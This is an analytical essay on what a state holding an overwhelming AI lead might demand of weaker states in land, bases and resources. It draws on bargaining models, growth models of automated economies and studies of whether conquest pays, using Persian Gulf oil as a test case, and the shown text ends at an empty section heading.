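# Land, Military Bases and Natural Resources: What a State Dominant in AI Could Demand from Weaker States

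## What a dominant state could want, and why a weaker one might give in

Powerful states have often pressed weaker ones to hand over land, admit foreign troops or give up raw materials. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make such demands harder to refuse. If an overwhelming lead in AI gave one country a similar lead in weapons and industry, others might be unable to restrain it. Here, "dominant state" means a country with such a lead, and "weaker state" means any state that could not win a war against it, even one that is rich or has nuclear weapons. No country is dominant today, so this analysis draws partly on theory and partly on what strong states have done with smaller advantages.

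### Land, bases and resources

A dominant state that takes territory takes ownership of the land, and everyone and everything inside the new border comes under its government. A base requires much less, only permission to keep forces or installations on land that still belongs to the host, which goes on governing its own people outside the base. With resources, the dominant state may want access, meaning the right to mine a deposit or buy what it produces, or it may want the income. Economists call this income resource rent, the money that an owner of scarce land or a scarce deposit receives beyond the cost of using it. A foreign state can collect rent through a contract or a share in a mining company, without sending troops.

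A dominant state can get land, bases or resources by buying them, by threatening harm, by withholding something the other side needs, or by seizing them. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. A sale does not prove that the seller felt free to refuse. The political scientist James Fearon, who recounts these cases in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, adds that military threats made in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana.

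Threatening and withholding are both coercion, which means getting another state to give something up by making refusal painful. Fearon explains the 1991 war over Kuwait by the fear that if Iraq dominated the oil trade, it could withhold oil to bargain hard with the United States, which relied on it.

Seizure differs from coercion because the owner does not decide whether to give in. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in this way, and the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* illustrates the difference with Hitler's conquests. Germany took Poland by fighting, while its troops entered Denmark almost unopposed. Russia occupied Crimea in 2014 without first threatening to attack unless Ukraine gave it up. This was a fait accompli, a sudden seizure that leaves the owner to accept the loss or start a war. *By fait accompli, not coercion*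 (Altman 2017) shows that states usually take land this way, and the National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports Altman's count of 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book, adds that large conquests have declined since 1945, but states still seize small areas and then try to avoid a war, although international law forbids such seizures.

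### Could AI give one state such a lead?

The usual term for an overwhelming lead is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires the holder to be able to get its way across all levers of power and also to keep that position indefinitely. A state could fall well short of these standards and still be too strong for a particular neighbour to resist. To force that neighbour to give up a port or a mine, it needs a lead only over the neighbour and anyone willing to fight on the neighbour's behalf.

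*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who expect AI to bring a decisive advantage, and lays out their reasoning. They expect AI systems to do most of the work of AI research at some point. Progress would then compound, and whoever reached that point first, even by a little, would pull further ahead. The leader would use its systems for weapons design, cyberattack, missile defence and factory automation, until it could disarm rivals quickly and with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the acceleration is fast enough.

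*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that research should accelerate sharply once the total cognitive labour of AI systems rivals that of humans, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. At the accelerated pace, a rival two years behind the leader would be missing about twenty years of progress at today's rate, unless it could copy the leader's work.

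The second camp's argument concerns that proviso. Technologies spread through trade, copying, spying and hiring, a process known as diffusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a note within Grace's guide, points out that new inventions usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a coalition, before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else. A great power would need a much smaller jump. A state that already produced a quarter of the world's output would match all the others combined if its productivity tripled.

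*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rival states could catch up with the leader in AI. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival with today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one whose systems are only slightly behind. With current cybersecurity, developers cannot stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and a country that fears being left behind may also turn to sabotage. All this protects the leader's main competitors more than it protects small countries, since a stolen model still needs data centres to run on.

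A third group doubts that intelligence converts into military dominance at all. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that war would still involve gambles even if an AI could outthink and outpace human commanders. The German breakthrough in France in 1940 depended on the defenders failing to spot it in time, and a cleverer planner could have found the best gamble but not made it safe. Opponents also adapt, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jamming and simple netting against drones. Heavy fighting uses up equipment quickly, so the rate of resupply limits what even a brilliant army can do. Computers with no connection to outside networks remain hard to reach by cyberattack, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on their owner's core interests. Finally, military victory does not guarantee control,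 as in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

Most of this concerns war between advanced militaries. Weisiger expects the gap to widen between forces that use AI well and those that do not, and he cites the Iraq War as a warning to armies unprepared for modern battle. Many weaker states are closer to Iraq's position than to a great power's. If factories were automated, resupply would also be less of a limit. His point about occupation holds up better, but it applies mainly to inhabited land. A dominant state could run a radar station on an empty coast without a population's consent, and it may need only a compliant ministry to secure a mining contract.

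*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a February paper from OpenAI, says that only a few countries produce frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, but that many groups are not far behind. It puts the American stock of AI chips at more than five million, by a rough estimate, yet judges that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the systems were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has little reason to understate their effect. The paper adds that the gap between countries could widen later, because only the United States and perhaps China could reach the important thresholds if these require far more computing than anyone has yet bought. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), published in October,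 quotes President Trump's claim that America is leading China and everyone else, but still treats a decisive advantage as a possibility. Such an advantage, it says, could replace the present anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. These papers suggest that the world is still some way from one state dictating terms to the rest, though the gap may have shifted since February because the field moves fast.

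### Why a weaker state might not fight

Suppose one state did gain a dominant lead in AI. Fearon's article contains the standard model of what happens when two states want the same thing and one is stronger. It assumes that war destroys something on both sides, so there must be some way to divide what they want that both would prefer to fighting.

Let the prize, say a province with a mineral field, be worth 1. The strong side would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. Win or lose, the weak side would suffer damage worth 0.2 on the same scale. It can expect (1 − *p*) − 0.2 from fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large.

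| Strong side's chance of winning (*p*) | What the weak side expects from war | Least share it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | nothing |
| 0.95 | 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 | nothing |

At 0.6, the strong side must leave its opponent a fifth of the prize. From 0.8 upwards, it can demand everything and get it without fighting. At 0.95, the weak side would give up the province and a further 0.15 to be left in peace, so the strong side can demand more than the province itself. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), makes the general point that, on this view, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

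The strong state's own costs also determine whether its threat is believable. If war would cost it 0.3, then at *p* = 0.95 fighting is worth only 0.65 to it, and a weak state that knows this can hold out for as much as 0.35. If the cost falls to 0.05, the weak state can hold out for at most 0.1. A lead in AI that made victory more likely and lowered the strong state's costs would therefore reduce what the weaker state could hold out for in two ways.

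The weak side's cost of 0.2 would change with the demand, because Fearon's model measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. A war that wrecked the country would cost many times what a stretch of coast is worth, so a government has strong reason to grant the base. If the nation's survival is at stake, the same war might cost only 0.02, and then even at *p* = 0.95 the weak side fights unless the strong side leaves it 0.03. Resources should be the easiest of the three to settle, since money can be split into small amounts. Territory was also easy to divide when princes bought and partitioned it, but Fearon thinks nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to win support for such trades at home.

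If a peaceful deal always exists, something must explain why states sometimes miss it. Fearon gives two main reasons, and AI bears on each.

The first is hidden information. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were sure that Japan would not dare attack. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances of winning at fifty-fifty, based on intelligence and army reforms that Japan could not reveal without losing their benefit. AI may be even harder to observe than an army. Pruet and colleagues note that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to tell from outside a small data centre what has been discovered there. A dominant state might therefore have a 0.95 chance of winning while its target believes the chance is 0.6. The target would then refuse terms that it would have accepted had it known the true odds.

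The second is the lack of a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be costly or impossible. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to stay moderate later. Let its chance of winning be *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. Fearon shows that its opponent does better by attacking at once whenever

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the opponent's cost of war and δ, a number below 1, is the weight of the next period relative to this one. Take δ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2. If the strong side's chance is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.95, the left side is 0.255 and the right side only 0.002, so the opponent should strike before the lead matures. If the chance is rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the left side is slightly negative, and striking early gains nothing. The danger of preventive war lies with rivals near parity; for a state that was already hopelessly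 outmatched, the model contains no such temptation. Powell (2006) likewise traces a family of wars to large, rapid shifts in power, and *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that governments fearing for their country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to stop a rival's AI.

Strong states have succeeded less often in the historical record than the table suggests. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) separates deterrence, which aims to keep things as they are, from compellence, which demands a change, and gives compellence a success rate of 35%. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, likewise finds that strong states prevail only a third of the time. These counts include only cases where a state made a threat. They leave out weak states that gave in before being threatened, so they probably understate what power achieves. The low success rates still need explaining, because the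 model predicts that a badly outmatched target will yield.

One explanation for why weaker states resist threats is that giving in damages their reputation and invites further demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) found, in a data set of more than 200 threats, that states were more likely to give in when they did not expect further challenges. *Goliath's Curse*, a study of threats against much weaker states, argues that a challenger could compensate the target for the reputational damage with side payments or a smaller demand, but that military strength worsens the information problems that make this difficult. Pauly's explanation is that targets expect to be punished even if they comply.

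Demands for land and bases make the difficulty worse, because handing them over can put the taker in a stronger position to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused and fought a far larger country, Fearon writes, largely because they did not trust him to stop there. Their choice fits the model if the prize is everything they expected to lose, rather than the islands alone. If that is worth 10 and the war still costs 0.2, then even a 5% chance of winning makes fighting worth 0.3, compared with 0 for surrendering it all.

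## An automated economy that runs short of land and energy

A state with such a lead would already be very rich, so it is not obvious why it would want a neighbour's coastline or copper. Japan has few natural resources per person and grew wealthy anyway, because most of what a modern economy produces depends on skilled people and good machines. The argument that AI would change this assumes that machines will do almost all the work, and nobody knows whether they will. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even, where explosive growth means world output rising by more than 30% in a year.

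### What machines could not make more of

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, describes this scenario in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. At present, new factories need workers, and the number of workers grows slowly, so each extra factory adds less than the one before. If AI systems did the thinking and robots did the manual work, factories could produce the workforce for more factories. Industry would then keep doubling, like bacteria in a dish, until it used up the resources around it.

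Shulman thinks that interval could be short. An advanced AI chip cost about $30,000 when he spoke, which a professional on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. A chip that did the same work around the clock would earn the price of a second chip in under two weeks, though he expects chips to cost more if everyone tries to expand at once. Solar panels in sunny deserts already take only about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them, and he thinks better technology could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones, and a machine economy would be very complex. Shulman accepted the pattern but attributed much of it to the effort animals put into finding food and the years humans spend learning. An AI system has to learn a skill only once, and engineers can then copy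 it onto any number of chips.

An automated economy can keep doubling only until it runs short of something factories can't produce. Ores may not run short first. Miners have so far avoided predicted shortages by turning to poorer deposits, and with plentiful energy they could keep doing so. Energy is a harder limit, because solar panels take up land and the Earth can shed only so much heat. By Shulman's figures, humanity uses roughly 10¹³ watts, while sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% of that would give 10¹⁶ watts, a thousand times present use. That is about a million watts for each person alive, enough to run 50,000 computers as efficient as the human brain, which uses only 20. Industry would reach this limit after ten doublings, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month.

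Scarcity would start to slow growth before it stopped it. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A*K*^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If everything that matters can be built, β is 1, and twice the machines give twice the output. Fixed land pulls β below 1. At β = 0.8, doubling the machines raises output by only 74%. Even so, growth keeps accelerating in their model as long as β is above 0.68, because a larger economy also produces more inventions, and they take the strength of that effect from US data. A formula of this kind lets machines stand in for land without end, on steadily worse terms. A limit on how much heat the planet can radiate is less forgiving.

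### How far a tenth of the United States would go

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom work out how much growth the limits would allow. A rough sum for one country gives an idea. The United States has about 9.1 million square kilometres of land. Sunlight there averages something like 200 watts per square metre, counting nights and cloud, and an ordinary panel turns about 20% of it into electricity. Panels on a tenth of the land would yield

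0.1 × (9.1 × 10¹² m²) × 200 W/m² × 0.2 ≈ 36 × 10¹² W

or 36 terawatts. Americans use around 94 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy a year (the energy in fuels and other sources before anyone converts it), which averages out at 3.1 terawatts. The panels would supply about 12 times as much, which is between three and four doublings.

The sunlight figure fits with Shulman's. His 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, comes to about 390 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, so 200 on the ground implies that roughly half gets through. The coverage assumption is more generous. Solar farms leave gaps to keep rows from shading each other, and Alaska, about a sixth of the land, gets far less sun than Arizona. But panels should improve, and Shulman thinks 40 or 50% efficiency is achievable.

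| Panels | Yield | Multiple of present US use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of US land, 20% efficient | 36 TW | 12 | 3.5 |
| The same, but half the area is gaps | 18 TW | 6 | 2.5 |
| A tenth of US land, 45% efficient | 82 TW | 26 | 4.7 |
| All US land, 20% efficient | 364 TW | 117 | 6.9 |

Large changes in the assumptions change the answer by only a few doublings. The time each doubling takes matters much more. If energy use grows in step with output, and output doubles about every 30 years, as it has in recent history, three and a half doublings take about a century. At one doubling a year they take three and a half years, and at one a month they take three and a half months.

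Nuclear power would relax the limit considerably, since reactors need little land. But reactors add heat to the planet, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Shulman notes that with enough reactors the oceans would eventually boil. Reactors producing the 36 terawatts of electricity in the example above would give off roughly three times that in heat. This is about 0.05% of the incoming sunlight and would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. At 10¹⁶ watts, the warming would be several degrees. The United States could therefore get its first few doublings from reactors, if it allowed them, without covering a tenth of the country in solar panels.

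Output can also grow faster than energy use. In recent years, some AI tasks have come to need a hundredth of the computation they once did, so the same energy can support more than six doublings in the output of those tasks. Designing a drug or writing a legal opinion also takes very little energy compared with making steel. An economy that produced mostly services and ideas could therefore keep growing long after its energy supply levelled off, while one that built vast numbers of drones and ships would be constrained sooner.

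### Who would collect the rent

Suppose a desert plot can produce electricity worth $100,000 a year, and the panels and their upkeep cost $80,000 a year. The remaining $20,000 is the resource rent, which the plot's owner can charge for its use. If robots cut the cost of panels and upkeep to $10,000, the owner can charge $90,000, provided good sites are scarce and the electricity still sells for $100,000. The landowner captures the gain because competing robot makers drive down the price of robots, while no one can add to the supply of good sites.

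In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects something like this on a huge scale. Existing capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources, and governments could auction rights to those resources at market rates without discouraging much production. He imagines someone who might earn $500,000 a year in wages but could receive $100 million as a share of resource income. The figures are illustrative, but they show how small he expects wages to be relative to resource income.

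Two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, gave a different answer in June 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked them what would still be scarce after automation. Imas began with people, because some goods are worth more when a human made them or took part. In one of his experiments, buyers with real money at stake valued a unique art print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, spending could shift to human company and care, and the price of everything else would drop.

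In the plot example, that would mean electricity falling to, say, $30,000. The rent would then return to $20,000, where it was before the robots came. Trammell guesses the opposite, because he expects new machine-made goods to keep appearing. He compares today's forecasters to a Mongolian economist of 1400, who might have predicted that once horses, yogurt and yurts became plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. People found other things to buy.

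Patel and Imas took the opposite view of land from Shulman, but they were discussing housing and he was discussing places to put industry. Patel observed that a house is valuable today largely because it is near other people, which will matter less to production in future. Imas added that a tax on land values would therefore raise too little to pay for large social programmes. Both views could be right if city plots lost value while sunny or mineral-rich wilderness gained it. That would be awkward for a weaker state, because its most valuable land would have the fewest people living on it to object to another state's demands.

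A government might also be slower than a consumer to decide that it had enough. Trammell mentions that arms races over political and religious influence might lead some people to accumulate wealth without limit. A state afraid of a rival has a similar reason to keep building, and Shulman thinks military competition could occupy a significant part of industry. He argues that power would come to depend more on natural resources than on the size and skill of a population. By his rough figures, Singapore has 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. Crowding does Singapore little harm today, but in his scenario sparsely populated countries would own land and resources that everyone else was short of. Other states might buy these, or seize them if that were cheaper.

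### Could one country outgrow the rest?

All this matters to weaker states only if somebody is strong enough to press them. Tom Davidson describes a way of getting there without a war in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay. When countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if output can buy more AI workers, which produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

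Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting size and *k* sets how strong the feedback is. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the country's current size, so a country twice as big grows twice as fast, and the gap widens. With *k* = 0.01, two countries that start at 2 and 1 develop as follows.

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
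| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 96% |

At *t* = 50 the equation gives the larger country an infinite output, which no real economy can have. Growth would stop earlier, at a ceiling set by technology and resources, and the smaller country could then catch up. Once both had the same technology, their relative output would depend on their resources. Australia has about 7.7 million square kilometres of land, so if sunlight alone set the ceiling, Australia's would be more than four-fifths as high as that of the United States, despite its much smaller population. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have a reason to acquire more resources while its lead lasted.

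Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If two more countries of size 1 joined the smaller country in the table, the three together would start at 3 and reach 7.5 by *t* = 20, when the larger country would have only 3.33. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter would exceed total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

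No country can make everything it needs, either. Semiconductor production runs through many countries, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Davidson thinks a leader could bear this. Even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and an economy that doubled every few months would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate gradually, or use its strong position to get trade terms that preserved its lead. His examples are manufactured goods, and cleverness can replace a lost supplier of those, but it can only help a country that loses its ore supply make do with poorer deposits. A leader trying to become self-sufficient might therefore press hardest for secure access to foreign mines.

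Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single published graph made it much easier to build similar systems. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. To prevent diffusion, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson thinks it might do this if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI to run the state, or if a bloc of allies tightened today's export controls on chips to leave authoritarian rivals behind.

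He also expects companies to take the technology to wherever the factories and materials are. An American AI system might direct German workers in a German plant, and the robots they built would be in Germany, ready to build more. German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for the work, but a monopolist could keep those gains for itself. Similarly, a country with a mineral deposit could keep much of the rent if it could choose between rival AI suppliers, but if only one supplier could automate the mine, it could take most of the rent through its prices.

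*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead fades and when it grows. It tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, use of AI, hardware and sometimes capital. Better technology leads to wider use, which yields experience that improves the technology further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Diffusion and the difficulty of expanding quickly tend to narrow the gaps. A much simpler calculation shows why the balance between these forces matters. If a lead starts at 10%, and each year feedback adds a fifth of the gap while copying removes three-tenths of it, the lead falls to 5.9% after five years. If copying removes only a tenth, the lead grows to 16.1% in that time and keeps growing.

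Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found that lasting dominance could come from AI that rapidly improves itself or from ordinary reinvestment. A follower can more easily delay or prevent dominance from reinvestment, provided it acts while the gap is small. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can rely on it and control it, so the results show which patterns are possible and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out gaps in land and mineral deposits, which a follower cannot close by copying the leader.

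Diffusion also gives less protection when the leader is growing faster. In the conversation with Patel, Imas said that freely available models might stay six to nine months behind the best ones, so the whole world would soon have whatever the leaders had. But in six months the leader's industry would grow by a factor of 1.4 if it doubled every year and by a factor of 64 if it doubled every month, and the follower would start out smaller by that factor.

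### Leases, oceans and space

A country that ran short of sites could find more without seizing them from other states, beginning with its own land. By the calculation above, the United States would still have nine-tenths of its land left after the first three and a half doublings, although people might well refuse to have the rest covered. Rich countries already restrict building so tightly that housing in New York or San Francisco sells for several times what it costs to construct. Shulman expects industry to go where governments welcome it, and gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering favourable conditions. A small state that could multiply its income a hundredfold by leasing out desert would probably agree without being threatened. Leasing is the most peaceful way for a dominant state to get what it needs from other states, and it leaves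 the host with ownership and some of the rent.

Much larger areas belong to nobody. States claim only a minority of the Earth's surface, and most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica. Floating platforms could collect some of it, and desalinated water could open up deserts such as the Sahara, though those belong to states. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy and room to shed heat as the Earth. Once industry could get there cheaply, states would have little reason to quarrel over a neighbour's desert, and a rich society might prefer to leave the seas empty and do its computing in orbit.

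The same abundance could make a temporary lead permanent. Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that machinery which doubles 12 times in a year ends up 4,096 times as numerous. A state with a year's head start might have robots on the Moon and every asteroid before anyone else arrived, and the latecomers would be too weak to remove them. Even equally good technology would not help the latecomers by then, because the resources would already be taken. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but a state might be able to occupy an asteroid with machines without claiming it.

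Forethought is less certain that the first to arrive would get everything. A country with 60% of world output might secure only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others saw what was coming and raced to claim their own. Space would then lock in existing shares without itself making anyone dominant, so a country that had reached 90% by growing faster would keep its 90% after losing its technological lead. Unclaimed resources would give a dominant state less reason to want its neighbours' land, but would also leave those neighbours permanently unable to refuse demands made for other reasons, such as a demand for a well-placed harbour or radar site.

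Distance does not solve the problem of heat on Earth either. If the planet's capacity to radiate heat became the limit, Shulman suggests, governments might hand out quotas, perhaps by population or past economic output. A weaker state's quota would then be a resource it could sell or be pressured to give up. A dominant state could also ignore the quotas and, without invading anyone, use up capacity that belonged to every other country.

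## Seizing Persian Gulf oil: a test of whether conquest pays

Taking another country's resources by force makes economic sense only if they are worth more than the war and occupation would cost. The oil and gas of the Persian Gulf make a good test. They earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of the oil lies under small or thinly populated countries, and for decades the United States has been strong enough to take it. Yet it has left the oil with its owners and paid for what it used. The reasons for that choice show what AI would have to change before conquest became attractive.

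### Why productive countries gain less from conquest

For centuries powerful states conquered weaker ones, yet today they leave alone countries whose wealth would be easy to extract. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) attributes this change to rising productivity, which affects the profits of conquest in two opposite ways. A more productive country needs fewer soldiers and less equipment to win. But it also gives up more output at home for each person or machine it sends to war, a loss economists call the opportunity cost.

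A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a conquest would cost a poor country *C*. In a richer country, let a civilian worker produce *a* times as much and a soldier achieve *m* times as much. The richer country needs only 1/*m* as many soldiers, but each costs it *a* times as much, so the conquest costs

*C* × *a*/*m*

With *a* = 10 and *m* = 2, conquest costs the richer country five times as much. If soldiers had improved as fast as workers, it would cost the same. Coe and Markowitz find that since at least 1950, investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian purposes, so *a* has grown faster than *m*.

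They then estimated upper and lower bounds on the profit from conquering the Gulf's oil and gas for two countries of very different productivity, the United States and Iraq. They based the costs on studies of comparable wars. One work they cite, a 2017 tally by Neta Crawford, puts the American wars after 2001 at $5.6 trillion, including veterans' care and homeland security. Both effects of productivity appeared in the results, but the opportunity cost outweighed the saving in soldiers and equipment by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

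A rough sum shows how such a valuable prize could lose money. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not come from *Crude Calculations*. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have about 55 million inhabitants and produce something like 16 million barrels of oil a day. If each barrel sells for $60 more than it costs to extract, a conqueror would collect

16 million × 365 × $60 ≈ $350 billion

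a year. Military planners often assume that holding down a hostile population takes 20 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants. That makes 1.1 million soldiers, most of the active-duty strength of the United States. An American soldier in Afghanistan cost around $1 million a year, so the garrison would cost $1.1 trillion. Allow another $50 billion for lost trade and investment, and the United States would lose $800 billion a year, before counting the invasion itself.

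Suppose a much poorer conqueror needs twice as many soldiers but pays only $30,000 a year for each. Its garrison costs $66 billion, and with the same loss of trade it still has a net gain of more than $230 billion. This calculation leaves out the risk of being driven out. Iraq tried to take part of this oil when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States expelled it within seven months.

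### What occupiers took from industrial countries

Oil is unusual because a conqueror can extract it without much help from the local population. Factories and offices need a cooperative workforce, and many scholars assumed that modern nationalism would keep conquered people from cooperating. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay*, examined the German occupations in both world wars, the interwar Allied occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. France's payments to Germany came to nearly a fifth of French output in 1940, when the occupation lasted only part of the year, and to well over a third in 1941 and 1942.

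This does not contradict the result for the Gulf, because the two studies count different things. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, points out that Liberman left out the cost of fighting, possible sanctions by other countries and the value of strategic territory. Liberman accepts that conquest typically does not pay once the costs of war and rivals' reactions are included. His evidence therefore bears most directly on a future in which winning the war costs little and nobody is strong enough to punish the winner. In the past, other states usually were strong enough. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, notes that Japan's expansion led to a clash with the far stronger United States, and that Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and a costly arms race. A dominant state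 would have much less to fear from such reactions.

Brooks also doubts that the occupied countries were typical. Countries that repel an invasion are never occupied, so the sample leans towards places that were easy to control. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France if Germany had invaded it. Eastern Europe, the only case after 1945, looks like a poor bargain. A study Brooks cites put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that spent in Eastern Europe.

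In his view, even an obedient population would now yield less. An invader that captured a country with a car industry used to get almost everything it needed to make cars. Now it might get only a transmission factory, while the engines and body panels came from countries it did not control. Foreign customers would also gradually switch to safer suppliers. Advanced economies depend on risky investment in new products, and an invader cannot credibly promise to leave the profits alone. It is also harder to tell whether an engineer is working on a difficult problem than whether a labourer is digging. Money can also be moved out of an invader's reach. When Iraq ransacked the computers in Kuwait City's banks, the deposits had already been transferred abroad electronically.

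AI could remove several of these obstacles. An occupier that brought its own AI systems and robots would depend less on local engineers and would not need to worry about how hard they worked. It could also watch the population more cheaply. Some scholars expected computers and photocopiers to help rebels, but Brooks reports Liberman's reply that cameras and databases would help the police more. Scattered supply chains would still protect a country that made one part of a complicated product, but they would do little for one whose main asset was ore or sunlight. Brooks confines his argument to the most advanced economies.

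He adds that investing abroad can give rich states much of what conquest would. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies, and he concluded that the United States was not at all willing to conquer Canada. President Trump has since spoken of making Canada the 51st state, so a state may still be interested in taking territory it has no economic need to conquer.

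The longer record does suggest that a country's sources of income affect what it fights for. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) measured how much states depended on income from land over 200 years. Across 160 statistical models, the more dependent states were more likely to compete militarily for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon, 2019) argues that states that rely less on income from land care less about controlling territory and more about reaching distant markets.

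Conquest may therefore have declined partly because fewer states depend on land for their income. If automation made land and energy scarce relative to everything else, even the richest economies could come to depend on land again and become more inclined to conquest, and democracy would not necessarily restrain them. However, the evidence comes from economies based on farming and mining, and a state that lives on rents from its own land is in a different position from one that has plenty of machines and needs somewhere to put them.

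### If people lost their economic value

One argument is that advanced AI would remove the main economic reason for peace. At present, most of an economy's output comes from people rather than natural resources or machines, so a conqueror would have to control the people to get most of the value. That is difficult, and an invasion would destroy much of what they produce and deprive the conqueror of a trading partner. Trade provides many of the same benefits without these problems.

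If AI systems could do all human work, wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine that did the same job. People would live mainly on income from property, which is much easier to take than labour. A conqueror could use its own AI systems to keep the captured country's production going, so it might also lose little trade. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that the conqueror would have no economic reason to keep the inhabitants. Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots* that conquerors can acquire land without its people by evicting or murdering them.

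The Gulf already resembles the world this argument describes, because much of its wealth lies in the ground and foreign companies and workers could extract it without most of the local population. If a shift in value from people to resources were enough to cause conquest, the Gulf's oil should have been a target long before advanced AI. The argument must also assume that the resources would be easy to seize and hold, but local people could still sabotage pipelines even if the economy no longer needed their work.

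The argument is stronger for other countries. A state with an educated workforce and modest mineral deposits has little worth seizing today apart from its people's skills. Full automation would remove that protection, and the deposits would make up more of what the state had to offer.

### Changing one input at a time

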